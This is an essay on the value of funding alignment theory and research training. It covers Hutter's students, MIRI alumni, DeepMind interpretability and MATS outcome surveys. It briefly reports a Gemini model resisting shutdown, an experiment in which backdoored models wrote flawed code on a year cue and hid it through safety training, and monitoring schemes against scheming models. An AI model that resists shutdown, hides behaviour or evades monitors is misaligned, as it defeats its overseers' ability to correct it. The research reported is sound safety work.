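If papers hardly mattered, cutting scientists off from them should do little damage. The First World War did this on a large scale. After 1914 scientists in the Allied countries and the Central Powers lost much of their access to each other's work, and a boycott of scientists from the Central Powers continued after the armistice. Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger examined the results in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (2018). (Waldinger is also the economist who studied the dismissal of German mathematicians.)

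They compared scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad with scientists who had relied on leading research from their own country. Both groups lived through the war, so the comparison removes much of the effect of its general disruption. Afterwards, the scientists who had relied on foreign work published fewer papers in the top journals, produced less research that earned Nobel nominations, and introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents. The decline was twice as large for those who had relied on the top 1% of research as for those who had relied on the top 3%.

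So a few excellent papers can matter a great deal to the people who build on them. The boycott also stopped scientists from meeting at conferences, which probably caused some of the damage. The more serious limitation here is that the readers were academic scientists. Companies may need the same papers only indirectly, after an academic has developed them further.

In medicine, Pierre Azoulay and colleagues (2019), as summarised by Arora and colleagues, found that an extra $10 million of NIH grants for an area of research led to 2.3 additional patents by private firms. More than half of the patents were for diseases other than those the grants were meant for. In energy, Kyle Myers and Lauren Lanahan found that for every patent produced by companies with Department of Energy grants, other companies produced three more. Companies were learning from other people's research, mostly without planning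 to, much as in Nelson's story about Pasteur's chickens.

Neither result shows whether industry benefits from research through papers or through people. An NIH grant pays for postdoctoral researchers as well as findings, and a drug company that patents something new may have hired one of those researchers. Both studies support public funding because they show that the benefits of research spread widely.

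More direct evidence that industry draws on papers comes from companies that publish their own work. Shvadron (2024), in *Essays on Corporate Science and Firms' Interactions with Academia*, found that outside scientists built on papers that firms published between 1990 and 2012, and that the firms then used the outsiders' findings in their own inventions. Because good papers attract attention from both outside scientists and the firms' inventors, Shvadron isolated the effect using the partly random way in which journals assign manuscripts to issues. Technological leaders and firms in emerging fields benefited most.

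AI developers fit that description, and debate is an example from alignment theory. Researchers at OpenAI proposed it in 2018, complexity theorists elsewhere have since worked on versions of it, and the Alignment Project now funds more of this work. If developers benefit as the firms in Shvadron's data did, they will gain most from outside theory in areas where they already have their own researchers. That would help work on debate but do little for agent foundations, which few companies pursue.

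### Why the surveys and the statistics disagree

The Carnegie Mellon managers said where their laboratories got information from public research, while Arora and colleagues estimated how much a company's output changed when more of a source became available. These are different questions, because a source can be indispensable and still be so plentiful that more of it makes no difference.

A hypothetical laboratory has ten researchers, who can each study 40 papers closely in a year. Together they can study 400 of the 2,000 papers their field publishes annually. If universities raise that total to 2,400, the laboratory still studies 400, though perhaps slightly better chosen ones. If it hires an eleventh researcher, it can study 440. The manager would truthfully name papers as the laboratory's most important source, because nearly all its outside ideas came from them. But a statistician tracking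 its output would find that it rose with the hire and hardly changed with the extra papers.

The survey also records some of people's contributions under other headings. Someone who joined the laboratory six years ago is no longer a recent hire, and when she finds a useful paper, the manager credits publications. Walsh acknowledged that the survey captured only the flow of new research, not the accumulated stock, which would include everything existing staff had learned at university.

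There is some direct evidence that laboratories with more trained researchers make more use of papers. In *Lens or Prism?*, Roach and Cohen (2012) matched 676 laboratories in the Carnegie Mellon survey to their patents. Laboratories where a larger share of staff held a PhD or medical degree reported using public research in more of their projects. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 39% more citations to journal articles and similar documents. Roach and Cohen call this only an association, since PhDs may cite more out of habit, and laboratories that plan to use science will hire scientists.

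They also found that patent citations miss much of what companies learn through consulting and joint projects, and much of the help that public research gives to projects already under way. This is another reason to distrust Pavitt's calculation that universities contributed less than their share of spending.

How far this applies to alignment depends on whether the field has too few readers or too few papers worth reading. The hypothetical laboratory could not keep up with 2,000 papers a year. If it worked on a narrow part of alignment theory with 100 relevant papers a year, its ten researchers could study every one and have most of their time left over. An eleventh reader would find nothing they had missed, but they would have time to give a good new theorem their full attention.

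Parts of alignment theory probably are that small. Very few people have published on prover-estimator debate, and a developer with a few capable theorists could keep up with all of it. If an efficient algorithm for the estimator exists, every such developer could use it within days of publication. An average over 25 broad fields of science would not show this. But most developers would need to have hired the theorists first, and few companies are likely to keep theorists on staff in case someone publishes a useful theorem.

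## Whether skills learned in alignment theory carry over to later work

A theorist who joins an AI company will probably have to work on something other than her thesis topic. Pavitt's argument still holds if she brings something the company can use besides her specific results, which might be general mathematical skill or judgement about which problems matter.

Suppose a researcher wrote her doctorate on agents that can tamper with their own rewards, and now works at a company that trains AI models. If one of her theorems rules out a training scheme the company was considering, a result has carried over. If she finds an error in a colleague's statistics, she is using mathematical skill. If she sees that a planned safety test will reward a model for hiding its mistakes, she is using judgement, which may have come from years of thinking about tampering.

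The difference matters to a funder because only work on alignment could have produced the theorem, while a physics doctorate might have prepared her equally well to check the statistics. Judgement is the hardest skill to trace to training, because many people already have opinions about what could go wrong when they choose alignment theory.

### Marcus Hutter's students

Marcus Hutter's research group has existed long enough for its students to have had careers. Hutter trained in particle physics and computer science, and since 2000 he has worked on universal artificial intelligence, the mathematical theory of an ideal agent called AIXI. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) described AIXI as a "sound and complete mathematical model for a super intelligent agent".

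AIXI extends the Solomonoff inductor with actions and rewards. For each plan π, it sums 2^−ℓ(q) × V(q, π) over every program q that fits its observations so far. Here ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits, and V(q, π) is the total reward the plan would earn if q correctly described AIXI's environment. AIXI follows the plan with the highest sum.

Suppose only two programs fit the observations, one 10 bits long and the other 12. The shorter one has four times the weight, so AIXI gives it a probability of 80%. Plan A earns 5 if the shorter program is true and nothing otherwise, an average of 4. Plan B earns 3 if the shorter program is true and 9 if the longer one is, an average of 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 9 = 4.2, so AIXI chooses B. In the full theory there are infinitely many programs, so nobody can build AIXI.

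Public money paid for much of this work. Hutter worked at IDSIA, a Swiss research institute, then at NICTA, a research centre funded by Australian governments, and at the Australian National University (ANU). *BibTeX of Marcus Hutter* credits the Swiss National Science Foundation for an early paper and the Australian Research Council for a 2024 textbook. In his thesis, Leike (2016) thanks ANU for scholarships that let him follow his academic interests "unrestricted".

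According to Hutter's *Available Jobs and Student Projects*, an ANU scholarship was worth around $30,000 a year, plus fees, for three to four years. That is $90,000–$120,000 per student, not including the supervisor's salary, which is about what a MATS fellow can receive for a summer and a year's extension.

Public databases are an incomplete record of these students. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Marcus Hutter* lists only one, Joel Veness. Theses and Hutter's *Marcus' Artificial Intelligence Page*, which records some of his hires, help identify ten. They include Nguyen, who wrote *Feature reinforcement learning agents*, and Daswani, who wrote *Generic Reinforcement Learning Beyond Small MDPs*, because both wrote ANU theses on a framework Hutter devised. There were probably others, especially on applied projects such as computer vision.

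| Doctoral student | Subject of doctorate | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | Machine intelligence | Co-founded DeepMind, co-wrote alignment papers |
| Paola Rancoita | Biostatistics | Medical statistics |
| Joel Veness | Practical approximations to AIXI | Capabilities research at DeepMind |
| Tor Lattimore | Theory of reinforcement learning | Decision-making algorithms, then provenance, at DeepMind |
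| Phuong Nguyen | Feature reinforcement learning | Unclear |
| Mayank Daswani | Feature reinforcement learning | Unclear |
| Jan Leike | Theory of universal agents | Alignment at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Tom Everitt | Safety of advanced agents | Alignment at DeepMind |
| Sultan Majeed | Simplified models for general agents | Unclear |
| Elliot Catt | Foundations of universal AI | Theory of learning at DeepMind |

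Three of the ten have worked on alignment, and one of them, Legg, also co-founded a company that mostly makes AI more capable. Three went into other AI research, one went into medical statistics, and the paths of the other three are unclear. Veness clearly did capabilities research, co-authoring DeepMind's work on a system that learned to play Atari games from the screen. The University of Alberta, where Lattimore was a postdoctoral researcher, describes his present work at DeepMind as provenance, which usually means tracing where data or AI-generated content came from. That could loosely count as safety work.

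Of the ten people, 30% went into alignment if none of the three unclear cases did, and 60% if all three did. Even if 30% is right, the sample is so small that the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Mentioning only Legg, Leike and Everitt would wrongly suggest that the group mainly trained alignment researchers. Hutter's *Research Projects of Marcus Hutter* describes work up to 2010 on image processing, cancer genetics and the theory of prediction.

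According to *HomePage of Marcus Hutter*, six of the ten worked at DeepMind, which one of them, Legg, had co-founded, and Hutter himself moved there in 2019. Legg knew what these people could do, so their jobs are partly evidence of the benefit of networks, which Martin and Tang count separately from skills. Pavitt worried that firms would poach trained researchers, but DeepMind also hired the person who trained them, which damaged the training. Hutter is still affiliated with ANU, but he can no longer hire there and co-supervises new doctoral students only in exceptional circumstances.

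### What they used of the theory

The most influential alignment work by Hutter's former students draws little on AIXI. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Leike, Legg, Dario Amodei and two colleagues published a method for training AI systems on human preferences, and companies later used versions of it to train chatbots. Legg and Leike wrote a follow-up with others in 2018 (ML Anthology, *Legg, Shane*).

In the 2017 experiments, a person watched two short clips of a simulated robot and chose the better one. A neural network learned to predict a reward for each moment in a clip. If the predicted rewards in clip A add up to R_A and those in clip B to R_B, the method assumes the person will prefer A with probability e^(R_A) ÷ (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B)). With totals of 2 and 1, this is 73%. Training corrects the network when its predictions differ from people's choices, while the robot learns to earn as much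 predicted reward as it can. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

The probability formula comes from the statistics of paired comparisons, which is decades older than AIXI. Leike's theoretical results concerned different questions. For example, training a robot on preferences doesn't require the theorem he had proved with Hutter, that AIXI can behave terribly if its designers measure program length in a badly chosen language. Such a language can make AIXI almost certain that any departure from some fixed habit will end its rewards forever, so it never tries anything else.

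Evidence of general skills is easier to find. In his thesis, Leike thanks his supervisor, Hutter, for "forcing me to be absolutely rigorous" in his mathematical arguments. This is direct testimony that he learned from his supervisor, though acknowledgements tend to be generous, and it agrees with Zellner's finding about problem-solving skills.

Judgement about which problems matter may also carry over. AIXI takes its reward as given, and anyone who has studied it knows that a perfect maximiser of the wrong reward would be a disaster. A natural next question is how to supply a reward that reflects what people want. In 2018 six researchers, including Hutter's former students Leike, Everitt and Legg, proposed an agenda for learning such a reward from people. But Christiano and Amodei had reached the same problem without studying under Hutter, so AIXI was at most one route to it.

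Everitt kept asking what a reward-seeking agent would want to control, but he changed the mathematics he used to study it. *Agent Incentives*, a 2021 paper he wrote with Legg and others (listed in ML Anthology), uses causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. One example is a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. Arrows run from the posts to the user's opinions and from the opinions to the clicks, so the system can earn more reward by changing the user's opinions. If designers instead reward it for the clicks they would predict from the user's original opinions, the path through the user's opinions disappears, and so does the incentive to change them.

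Some people do use results from the theory itself. dblp's bibliography of Marcus Hutter lists two safety papers he published in 2025 with Michael Cohen, who had studied with him at ANU before taking a doctorate elsewhere. One of the papers, co-authored with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, examines a common precaution in training language models, in which developers reward a model for good answers but penalise it for straying from an earlier version that imitates human writing.

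The paper argues that an imitator in unfamiliar circumstances can't rule out that people would do something odd, so the penalty for odd behaviour is small. If the imitator gives a strange action a probability of 1 in 1,000, a model that always takes that action incurs a penalty of ln 1,000, or about 6.9. The model may still take the action if this one-time penalty lets it collect high rewards for a long time afterwards. The theorists proved a version of this with the algorithmic information theory behind AIXI and then found signs of the same problem when they trained a real language model.

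### MIRI and its alumni

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, ran the best-known programme in agent foundations. Donors paid for it, so it was publicly funded only in the broad sense. While a doctoral student in Hutter's group, Leike wrote a paper with two MIRI researchers.

MIRI's most admired result is probably logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016. It describes how an ideal reasoner could assign probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't yet proved. The reasoner prices statements as a betting market does, so that no trader who computes efficiently can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. For example, before anyone has calculated a distant digit of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" should settle near 0.1. The method is far too slow for any serious problem, and no AI developer is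 known to use it.

The work of Evan Hubinger, who was at MIRI from 2019, carried over to later work much better. That year he and four co-authors, including Garrabrant, argued that training might produce a system with a goal of its own. If such a system understood that it was in training, it might behave well to avoid correction and pursue its own goal later. Hubinger then moved to Anthropic, where he led an experiment on this possibility, published in 2024.

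His team trained language models to behave badly in response to a cue. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with hidden flaws when it gave 2024. The researchers then applied standard safety training, but the bad behaviour mostly survived, especially in the largest models. Training against examples that provoked the bad behaviour sometimes taught the models to recognise the cue more precisely and so hide the behaviour better.

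Hubinger brought to Anthropic a description of a failure that nobody had yet observed, rather than a theorem. That description led to an experiment that someone working only from observed failures might not have tried, which is good evidence that judgement can carry over. His engineering skill came from earlier work, since he had created the programming language Coconut before he joined MIRI.

Buck Shlegeris followed a similar path, working at MIRI and later running Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm. In a 2023 study, Redwood had a weaker, trusted model check code written by a stronger model that might be inserting flaws on purpose. Assuming the worst about the stronger model resembles MIRI's way of thinking, but MIRI's older work does not cover how to set up the monitoring. Thomas Kwa, another former MIRI researcher, went to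 METR, which measures what AI systems can do.

These are the best-known people who worked at MIRI, so we can't infer from their careers what most people there went on to do. Others stayed close to the theory. Abram Demski, one of MIRI's main writers on agents that are part of the world they reason about, has continued to work on agent foundations since leaving.

In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent a catastrophe. It parted with its agent foundations team later that year. The decision counts against funding agent foundations for its results, at least if MIRI was right about the time available, but it has little bearing on whether the agent foundations programme trained people well.

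### What Google DeepMind's interpretability team dropped

Interpretability offers a different test, because one team changed its approach but kept most of its members. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had worked extensively on sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into parts that people can interpret. The method is based on a theory that networks represent concepts as directions in their internal activity and represent more concepts than they have neurons.

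At each step a network's activity is a long list of numbers, x. A sparse autoencoder has many more features than x has numbers, but it activates only a few of them for any given x and uses those to build an approximation, x̂. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λS, where the squared term measures the error in the approximation and S grows with the number or strength of the active features. Raising λ gives fewer active features and a worse approximation. Researchers hoped that each feature would stand for something recognisable, such as legal language or an intention to deceive.

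In March 2025 the team reported that it was giving this work a lower priority. It had tested whether the features helped detect harmful requests, including requests in a style absent from the detector's training data. A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in x and checks whether it exceeds a threshold, did better. Researchers had known how to build linear probes for years.

The team continued some work on sparse autoencoders, and in December 2025 it released a new set for outside researchers. But its own work moved towards problems where it could measure success, and towards trying the simplest method first. In July 2025, for example, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Nanda looked into reports that a Gemini model had resisted being shut down. They read the model's reasoning and changed its instructions to make clear that allowing the shutdown came before finishing the task,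 and the resistance disappeared. They concluded that the model had been confused about its priorities. By early 2026 other members were building probes to detect misuse of Gemini.

In this case, the specific results carried over badly, because a probe doesn't need a sparse autoencoder. The researchers' general skill with language models carried over well, but they had gained much of it by working with real networks, which an applied programme would also teach. As for judgement, they were willing to test their favourite method against a simple alternative and publish the result when it lost, which is some evidence that researchers can give up a framework. But they learned of the method's weakness from a practical test, and someone trained on such tests from the start might have made the comparison sooner.

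### Timaeus and Simplex

People who know a theory sometimes bring it with them into later work. Timaeus, the research group from which some of Resolution's founders came, grew partly out of work at the University of Melbourne. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician there, took up singular learning theory, which the Japanese statistician Sumio Watanabe had developed long before large language models. With the Melbourne statistician Susan Wei, the doctoral student Edmund Lau and others, Murfet helped develop a way to estimate one of the theory's central quantities for a neural network.

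This quantity, the learning coefficient λ, measures how complex a solution effectively is (it is unrelated to the λ of a sparse autoencoder). In the theory, a solution's score is roughly nL + λ ln n, where n is the number of training examples and L is the solution's average error, and a lower score is better. Suppose a simple solution has an error of 0.10 and a λ of 50, while a complicated one has an error of 0.09 and a λ of 200. The simple solution scores better until n reaches about 182,000, then the complicated one does. A model can therefore change abruptly from one solution to another as it sees more data.

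This bears directly on UK AISI's question about why some models memorise and others generalise. Timaeus has used the estimates to identify distinct stages in the training of small language models. The theory describes ideal Bayesian learning, though, which differs from ordinary training, so its success on small models is encouraging but doesn't show that it will hold for large ones.

Simplex, founded by Adam Shai and Paul Riechers, draws on computational mechanics, a branch of physics from the late 1980s concerned with what information about the past a system must store to predict the future. Riechers had learned it as a physicist, and Shai came from neuroscience. In 2024 they and three colleagues trained a small network to predict the output of a process with three hidden states, and asked what the network would represent internally.

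An ideal predictor would track the probability of each hidden state. Suppose it starts by giving each of the three states a probability of one third, then reads a symbol that the first state produces 80% of the time and the other two each produce 10% of the time. The probabilities become 80%, 10% and 10%. Any three probabilities that add up to 100% correspond to a point in a triangle, and computational mechanics predicts which points the predictor will visit as it reads more symbols. For this process, the points form a fractal. Shai, Riechers and their colleagues found the same fractal in the network's internal activity.

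Specific results clearly carried over in both cases, but people had to bring them to machine learning, because few researchers in that field would have read the original papers. Arora and colleagues' statistics can't easily separate the contribution of the results from that of the people. Neither theory began as alignment research, however. A funder in 1990 who wanted to help AI safety would have had no reason to choose computational mechanics, so the example supports funding basic research in general.

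### Engineering skill and attachment to a framework

Sceptics mainly doubt that theorists can build things, and worry that they will go on working on their theory whether or not it helps. The record of Hutter's group gives some support to the first doubt. About 17 years after AIXI was introduced, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter observed in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that theorists had proved many optimality results for it and related agents but had hardly studied their behaviour in experiments. In the same paper, they tested several of these agents in simple grid worlds. Veness had earlier built an approximation to AIXI that could play very simple games, so theorists had not ignored practice entirely, but a student could evidently earn a doctorate in the field without training a large network.

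Leike and Everitt learned to work with experimenters, and Leike led teams of them. These two cases show that a theorist can acquire the skill, but not how many fail to, because those who fail probably leave for other work and nobody writes about them.

AIXI Labs, a safety organisation that Cole Wyeth and others founded on Hutter's theory, is a good case for studying attachment to a framework. The Alignment Project helps fund it, so public money still supports work on AIXI. Its founders think powerful agents will come to resemble AIXI as they learn to plan over longer periods, though they say they need to make this claim more rigorous. They study idealised agents and hope to apply the safest designs to systems based on language models.

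A critic who commented on the announcement thought that AIXI solves the wrong problem. AIXI treats reward as a number to maximise, but developers use reward as a signal of what people want. An agent that ignores what the signal means will learn to cheat, so it is no surprise that theorists keep proving that AIXI cheats. The critic argued that today's training methods have lasted partly because they handle the signal fairly well. People can judge short tasks reliably, and training on human writing first makes it easier to predict how a model will generalise.

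The critic still called algorithmic information theory and Bayesian learning a potentially great toolkit, but would apply them to a different problem: how an agent can learn what a person wants. So even someone who rejects the framework can value the skills that come with it. Another commenter asked what would happen if the laboratory built a working AIXI. The founders replied that they would probably advise against training language models to be more like it, and that engineers usually create new capabilities before theorists explain them. They also conceded that, by some accounts, people who had thought a lot about AIXI or agent foundations had played key roles at companies that build the largest models.

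The founders seem able to change their minds. Wyeth now thinks superintelligence may arrive soon and is moving from curiosity-driven agent foundations towards direct safety work, partly because his earlier view of the limits of language models had led him to make bad predictions. AIXI Labs planned to do more experiments and was advertising for machine learning scientists, which suggests that theorists can't easily supply all the engineering themselves.

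### Selection or training

All these people may have been able before they arrived, and a group that admits only such people would look successful even if it taught them nothing. Legg wrote a master's thesis on Solomonoff induction in New Zealand years before he started a doctorate with Hutter. Leike had already published on software verification in Germany. Hutter requires students on his projects to have excellent grades in at least five pure mathematics courses, and he warns overseas applicants that they will typically need a good publication or top master's results to win a scholarship.

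Suppose, with invented figures, that 50% of a group's students go on to do important research, compared with 10% of doctoral students in general. If 40% of the group's students would have done so after a doctorate elsewhere, the group adds only 10 percentage points, not the 40 implied by comparing its students with doctoral students in general. Waldinger's study of German mathematicians suggests that strong supervisors improve their students' outcomes, but not that alignment theory trains people better than other mathematics.

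Selection explains general skill much better than it explains specific results. A gifted physicist would probably have been good at statistics whatever she studied, but Riechers could not have predicted the fractal without learning computational mechanics, and Cohen needed algorithmic information theory for his proof. Judgement falls between the two. Hubinger may have worried about deceptive AI before he joined MIRI, but working out how it could arise took five people a good deal of joint work, which is a reason to give MIRI some of the credit.

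Comparing people whom a programme only just accepted with people it only just turned away could test whether these skills carry over. Hutter's field could supply the second group, since *Launching new AIXI research community website reading group* says that more students apply to work with him than he can take. UK AISI could do something similar by following the junior researchers named in the Alignment Project's shortlisted proposals, funded or not, for five years and asking independent judges to rate their later work without knowing who had received a grant. With 101 proposals, only a difference of about 20 percentage points or more would be distinguishable from chance.

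## Where trained researchers go, and whether they would have come anyway

The Alignment Project announced its first awards in February 2026, so it is too early to know where the junior researchers on those projects will go. Most of the evidence about careers comes from MATS, which runs on donations and trains more experimenters than theorists. MATS has surveyed its alumni several times, and the results are encouraging, but they probably overstate how many people stay in the field.

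### What MATS alumni do

In 2024 MATS heard from 72 alumni of its first four programmes, 46% of the total. Of those 72, 49% worked or interned in alignment or AI control, and another 29% did alignment research independently, bringing the total to 78%. One person (1.4%) worked on capabilities.

Two more people reported capabilities work after MATS had finished its statistics, bringing the total to three. According to MATS, two of the three worked on Anthropic's pretraining team, which handles the first stage of training a language model, although one of them called the job "alignment and pretraining". The third worked with start-ups meant to improve AI safety, which doesn't sound much like capabilities research. Counting all three gives 4% (3 of 74), if nobody else replied late.

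The alumni who didn't reply matter more. Someone with a good alignment job has probably stayed in touch with MATS and has good news to share, while someone who left the field may not bother to answer. Suppose that 60 of every 100 alumni work in alignment, and that 60% of them reply, compared with 25% of the other 40. MATS would then get 36 replies from the first group and 10 from the second, which matches the survey's 46% response rate and its 78% of respondents in alignment. If every non-respondent had left alignment, the true share would be 36%, and if none had, it would be 90%.

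A survey also captures only one moment. One respondent was working with MIRI's agent foundations team, which MIRI parted with later the same year.

When it advertised its summer 2026 round, MATS reported that it had trained 446 fellows over four years. It said about 80% of alumni worked directly in AI safety or security, and about 10% had co-founded safety start-ups. According to an earlier MATS notice, these percentages apply to people who graduated before 2025, so they leave out the newest alumni, who have had the least time to find work.

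By autumn 2026 MATS had had 631 participants, according to its *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*. MATS's newer figure is that 75% of alumni from before 2026 work in alignment, transparency or security. If the 2025 graduates made up a third of that group, and the older alumni were still at 80%, only 65% of the 2025 graduates had jobs in the field. MATS gives no response rate for any of these later figures. "Security" also covers more than alignment, since MATS now trains people to protect the hardware and software that AI runs on.

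In a smaller follow-up, MATS contacted the 36 people who had finished a funded extension in July 2024, and 18 responded about five months later. Eleven worked full time on AI safety, four did some safety work, and three had no job. Most had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned this and succeeded. One person joined such a company, but not to work on safety. MATS attributed the unemployment partly to a shortage of safety jobs relative to the number of people who wanted them, which training more researchers would not fix.

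### Skill or a better résumé

Pavitt's argument depends on trainees learning something useful. If a fellowship mainly gives people a better résumé, it may help them get jobs that equally good applicants would otherwise have taken.

An analysis of MATS's 2025 alumni survey contradicts itself. The table on MATS's results page ranks improved skill just ahead of a stronger résumé, with professional connections third. The text below the table says instead that connections and résumés dominate and that alumni mention skill less often. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery*, which summarises the analysis, repeats that claim.

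The analysis in MATS (2026) has no named author. It is dated 10 May 2026 and was meant to help design that autumn's selection process. It uses MATS's own application records and mentors' ratings, so it almost certainly comes from inside MATS. A remark that someone had "saved" a problem "to project memory" suggests that an AI assistant did some of the work, which might explain the mismatch.

The table is the better guide because it gives the actual counts. Improved skills also came first in the 2024 survey, where 49% of people who had got past the first round of a job application said MATS had helped by improving their skills, and 38% said it had given them evidence of ability that employers could recognise. But the margin in the table is only 32 votes to 30, so the safest conclusion is that alumni value both.

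The same page can't reliably show how many alumni joined companies. It lists 94% of respondents from the latest cohort at AI safety organisations and 100% at leading AI companies, so either the categories overlap or there is an error. The survey had 123 respondents, a response rate of 28% if MATS asked all 446 fellows. That would be well below the 2024 rate, and the analysis recommends treating the results as an upper bound.

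### Whether they would have come anyway

Even a reliable 80% would not show how many people entered alignment because of the fellowship. In its review of the winter 2023–24 programme, MATS reported what fellows might otherwise have done that winter. They could choose more than one answer:

- 24% might have done alignment research without a mentor
- 13% might have done alignment research with a mentor
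- 21% might have worked at a technology company on something other than alignment
- 13% might have taken classes.

Depending on how much the first two groups overlap, between 24% and 37% might have been doing alignment research anyway. If 60 of every 100 alumni end up in alignment, as in the example above, the fellowship would be responsible for 23 to 36 of them. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different cohorts, and what someone would have done for one winter may not predict their career. Someone who planned to work at a technology company might have moved into alignment a year later, and someone who planned to do research alone might have given up.

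How much research time a fellowship adds also depends on when the fellow would otherwise have entered the field. It adds a whole career if the fellow would never have entered, but only one researcher-year (a year of full-time work by one researcher) if they would have entered a year later anyway.

Founders are probably the most valuable cases, and they disagree about how much credit MATS deserves. Marius Hobbhahn says Apollo Research "almost certainly would not have happened" without the fellowship, because founders need to know and trust each other and MATS brought them together. In the 2024 survey, a founder of Timaeus thought something like its research agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but more than a year later. Both were guessing what would have happened without MATS, and people who are grateful to a programme may give it too much credit.

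Thomas Larsen says on MATS's website that without the program he would have been teaching himself infra-Bayesianism, a mathematically demanding part of agent foundations, because he liked mathematics. He thinks he learned about alignment more than three times as fast at MATS. He went on to work at MIRI, then founded an organisation that lobbied for AI safety, and now works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the development of AI. This career would probably please a funder whose goal was to train people, though it might disappoint one hoping for theorems.

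In the 2024 survey, 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without any stipend. The stipend was $4,800 a month in the summer of 2023, so MATS apparently spent a good deal of money on people who would have come anyway. Gary Becker's theory, in which trainees accept low pay in return for valuable skills, would predict that some people would come without a stipend. But the people who can go without pay for ten weeks are not necessarily the best researchers, and cutting the stipend might exclude better ones who have no savings.

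The answer also concerns only the stipend. Someone who would have come unpaid still needed a mentor and somewhere to work. Alumni valued their peers and mentors most, with 82% naming peers and 72% naming mentorship as a large part of what they gained. A scheme that paid stipends without arranging supervision would miss much of the benefit.

Researchers could compare narrowly accepted applicants with narrowly rejected ones in Hutter's field, but this would be easier at MATS. In summer 2026, MATS accepted about 120 people and put about 63 more on a waiting list. It found that application data explained only about a quarter of the variation in mentors' later ratings, so some people on the waiting list were probably as good as some who got in. MATS could use public information to check both groups' jobs three years later, which would avoid the problem of alumni who don't reply. One cohort would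 be enough to distinguish a difference of about 15 percentage points from chance, and several cohorts together could reveal a smaller one.

### Companies that pay for training

Anthropic's fellowship is a counterexample to the poaching argument that companies will not pay to teach skills their rivals can use. It lasts four months, and Anthropic offered $3,850 a week for the groups starting in May and July 2026, plus about $15,000 a month for computing. Most fellows work with models and tools that outsiders can also use, and they aim to publish their results, so much of what they learn would be useful to a rival.

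Anthropic reports that over 35% of its more than 200 past fellows since early 2025 joined the company full time to work on AI safety. In an earlier recruitment notice, it said that over 40% of fellows in previous cohorts had received a full-time offer, and Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* gave a range of 25–50%. Not every offer leads to a hire, so the figures don't necessarily conflict.

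Each fellow costs about $125,000, with $65,000 for a four-month stipend and $60,000 for computing. At a hiring rate of 35%, Anthropic spends about $360,000 per hire, not counting mentors' time. It also gets four months of research and learns much more about how each person works than it would from an interview. This fits Acemoglu and Pischke's explanation of why firms sometimes pay for general skills, since a company that knows more about a researcher than its rivals do can keep part of the benefit.

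The research can be valuable as well. One fellow developed a method that needs only a handful of example attacks to block whole classes of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety rules. Anthropic later used the method as a key part of the protections on some of its models. The fellowship produced both a trained researcher and a result the company used.

OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot safety fellowship similar to Anthropic's, with a stipend, computing and mentors, running from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. The first group has not finished, so the two programs' hiring rates cannot yet be compared.

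These programmes are strong evidence that AI companies will pay for some safety training, but weaker evidence that they would pay for training in theory. Anthropic wants fluent Python programmers who can implement ideas quickly, and its fellows work on experimental projects in areas the company has chosen. Successful fellows have come from physics and mathematics, where somebody else had already paid for years of training. Anthropic has said that it can't sponsor visas for fellows, while MATS helps its fellows get them. None of this suggests that a company would pay for three years of work on a theory of agents, the part of training that a public funder would have most reason to cover.

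### Whether public money subsidises AI companies

Most new AI doctorates in the United States and Canada still lead to jobs in industry. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the share at 65% for 2024, down from a peak of 77% in 2022. Including people who were unemployed, self-employed or in some other category in the total lowers the 2024 share to about 63%.

Industry's share of graduates fell because more of them went into academia. Companies hired 280 graduates in 2022 and 288 in 2024, while the number going into academia rose from 79 to 145. Stanford HAI thinks this challenges the idea that universities are losing their AI experts. But these figures cover only first jobs, and a postdoctoral researcher may join a company two years later. MATS's 2024 survey included someone who was about to pause a doctorate to join Evan Hubinger's team at Anthropic.

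If each doctorate cost the public $250,000, roughly what CAIS assumed for five years of a PhD, the 288 graduates who went to industry in 2024 would have cost the public $72 million. The real figure is lower because companies, charities and students pay for some of it. It also isn't clear that the companies receive the benefit. If they compete hard for graduates, much of it goes to the graduates as higher salaries. In the model Arora and colleagues used, however, a larger supply of graduates makes research cheaper, so companies gain as well.

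A government might still be willing to fund this training. Governments fund engineering degrees knowing that most engineers will work for firms, because they expect the public to benefit from better products and higher tax revenue. The public also benefits if an alignment researcher makes a dangerous system safer, whoever pays the researcher's salary. The objection that public grants subsidize developers is strongest when a researcher trained in safety on a grant goes into capabilities research, because the developer gets a skilled employee while the public may face more risk.

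Funders could respond by lending money for training and forgiving the loans of anyone who works on safety for a few years. Someone would then have to decide which jobs qualify, and MATS's three capabilities cases show how difficult that can be. For example, a person on a pretraining team might spend most of their time removing dangerous material from the training data.

### Safety researchers inside companies

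Safety researchers are arguably most useful inside the companies that build the most powerful models, where they can study systems that outsiders can't examine and may be able to change how the company trains them. OpenAI's fellows, by contrast, get no access to its internal systems. A university theorist could prove that a training method is unsafe without knowing whether any company uses it, while a researcher at one of these companies could ask the people running the training.

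Safety jobs at companies depend on the employer's priorities. *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (The Next Web, 2026) noted that OpenAI announced the fellowship hours after *The New Yorker* reported that the company had dissolved two teams working on the risks of advanced AI. Researchers who lose a safety job may find it easiest to move to another team at the same company. Their work can also have commercial uses, as training on human preferences did.

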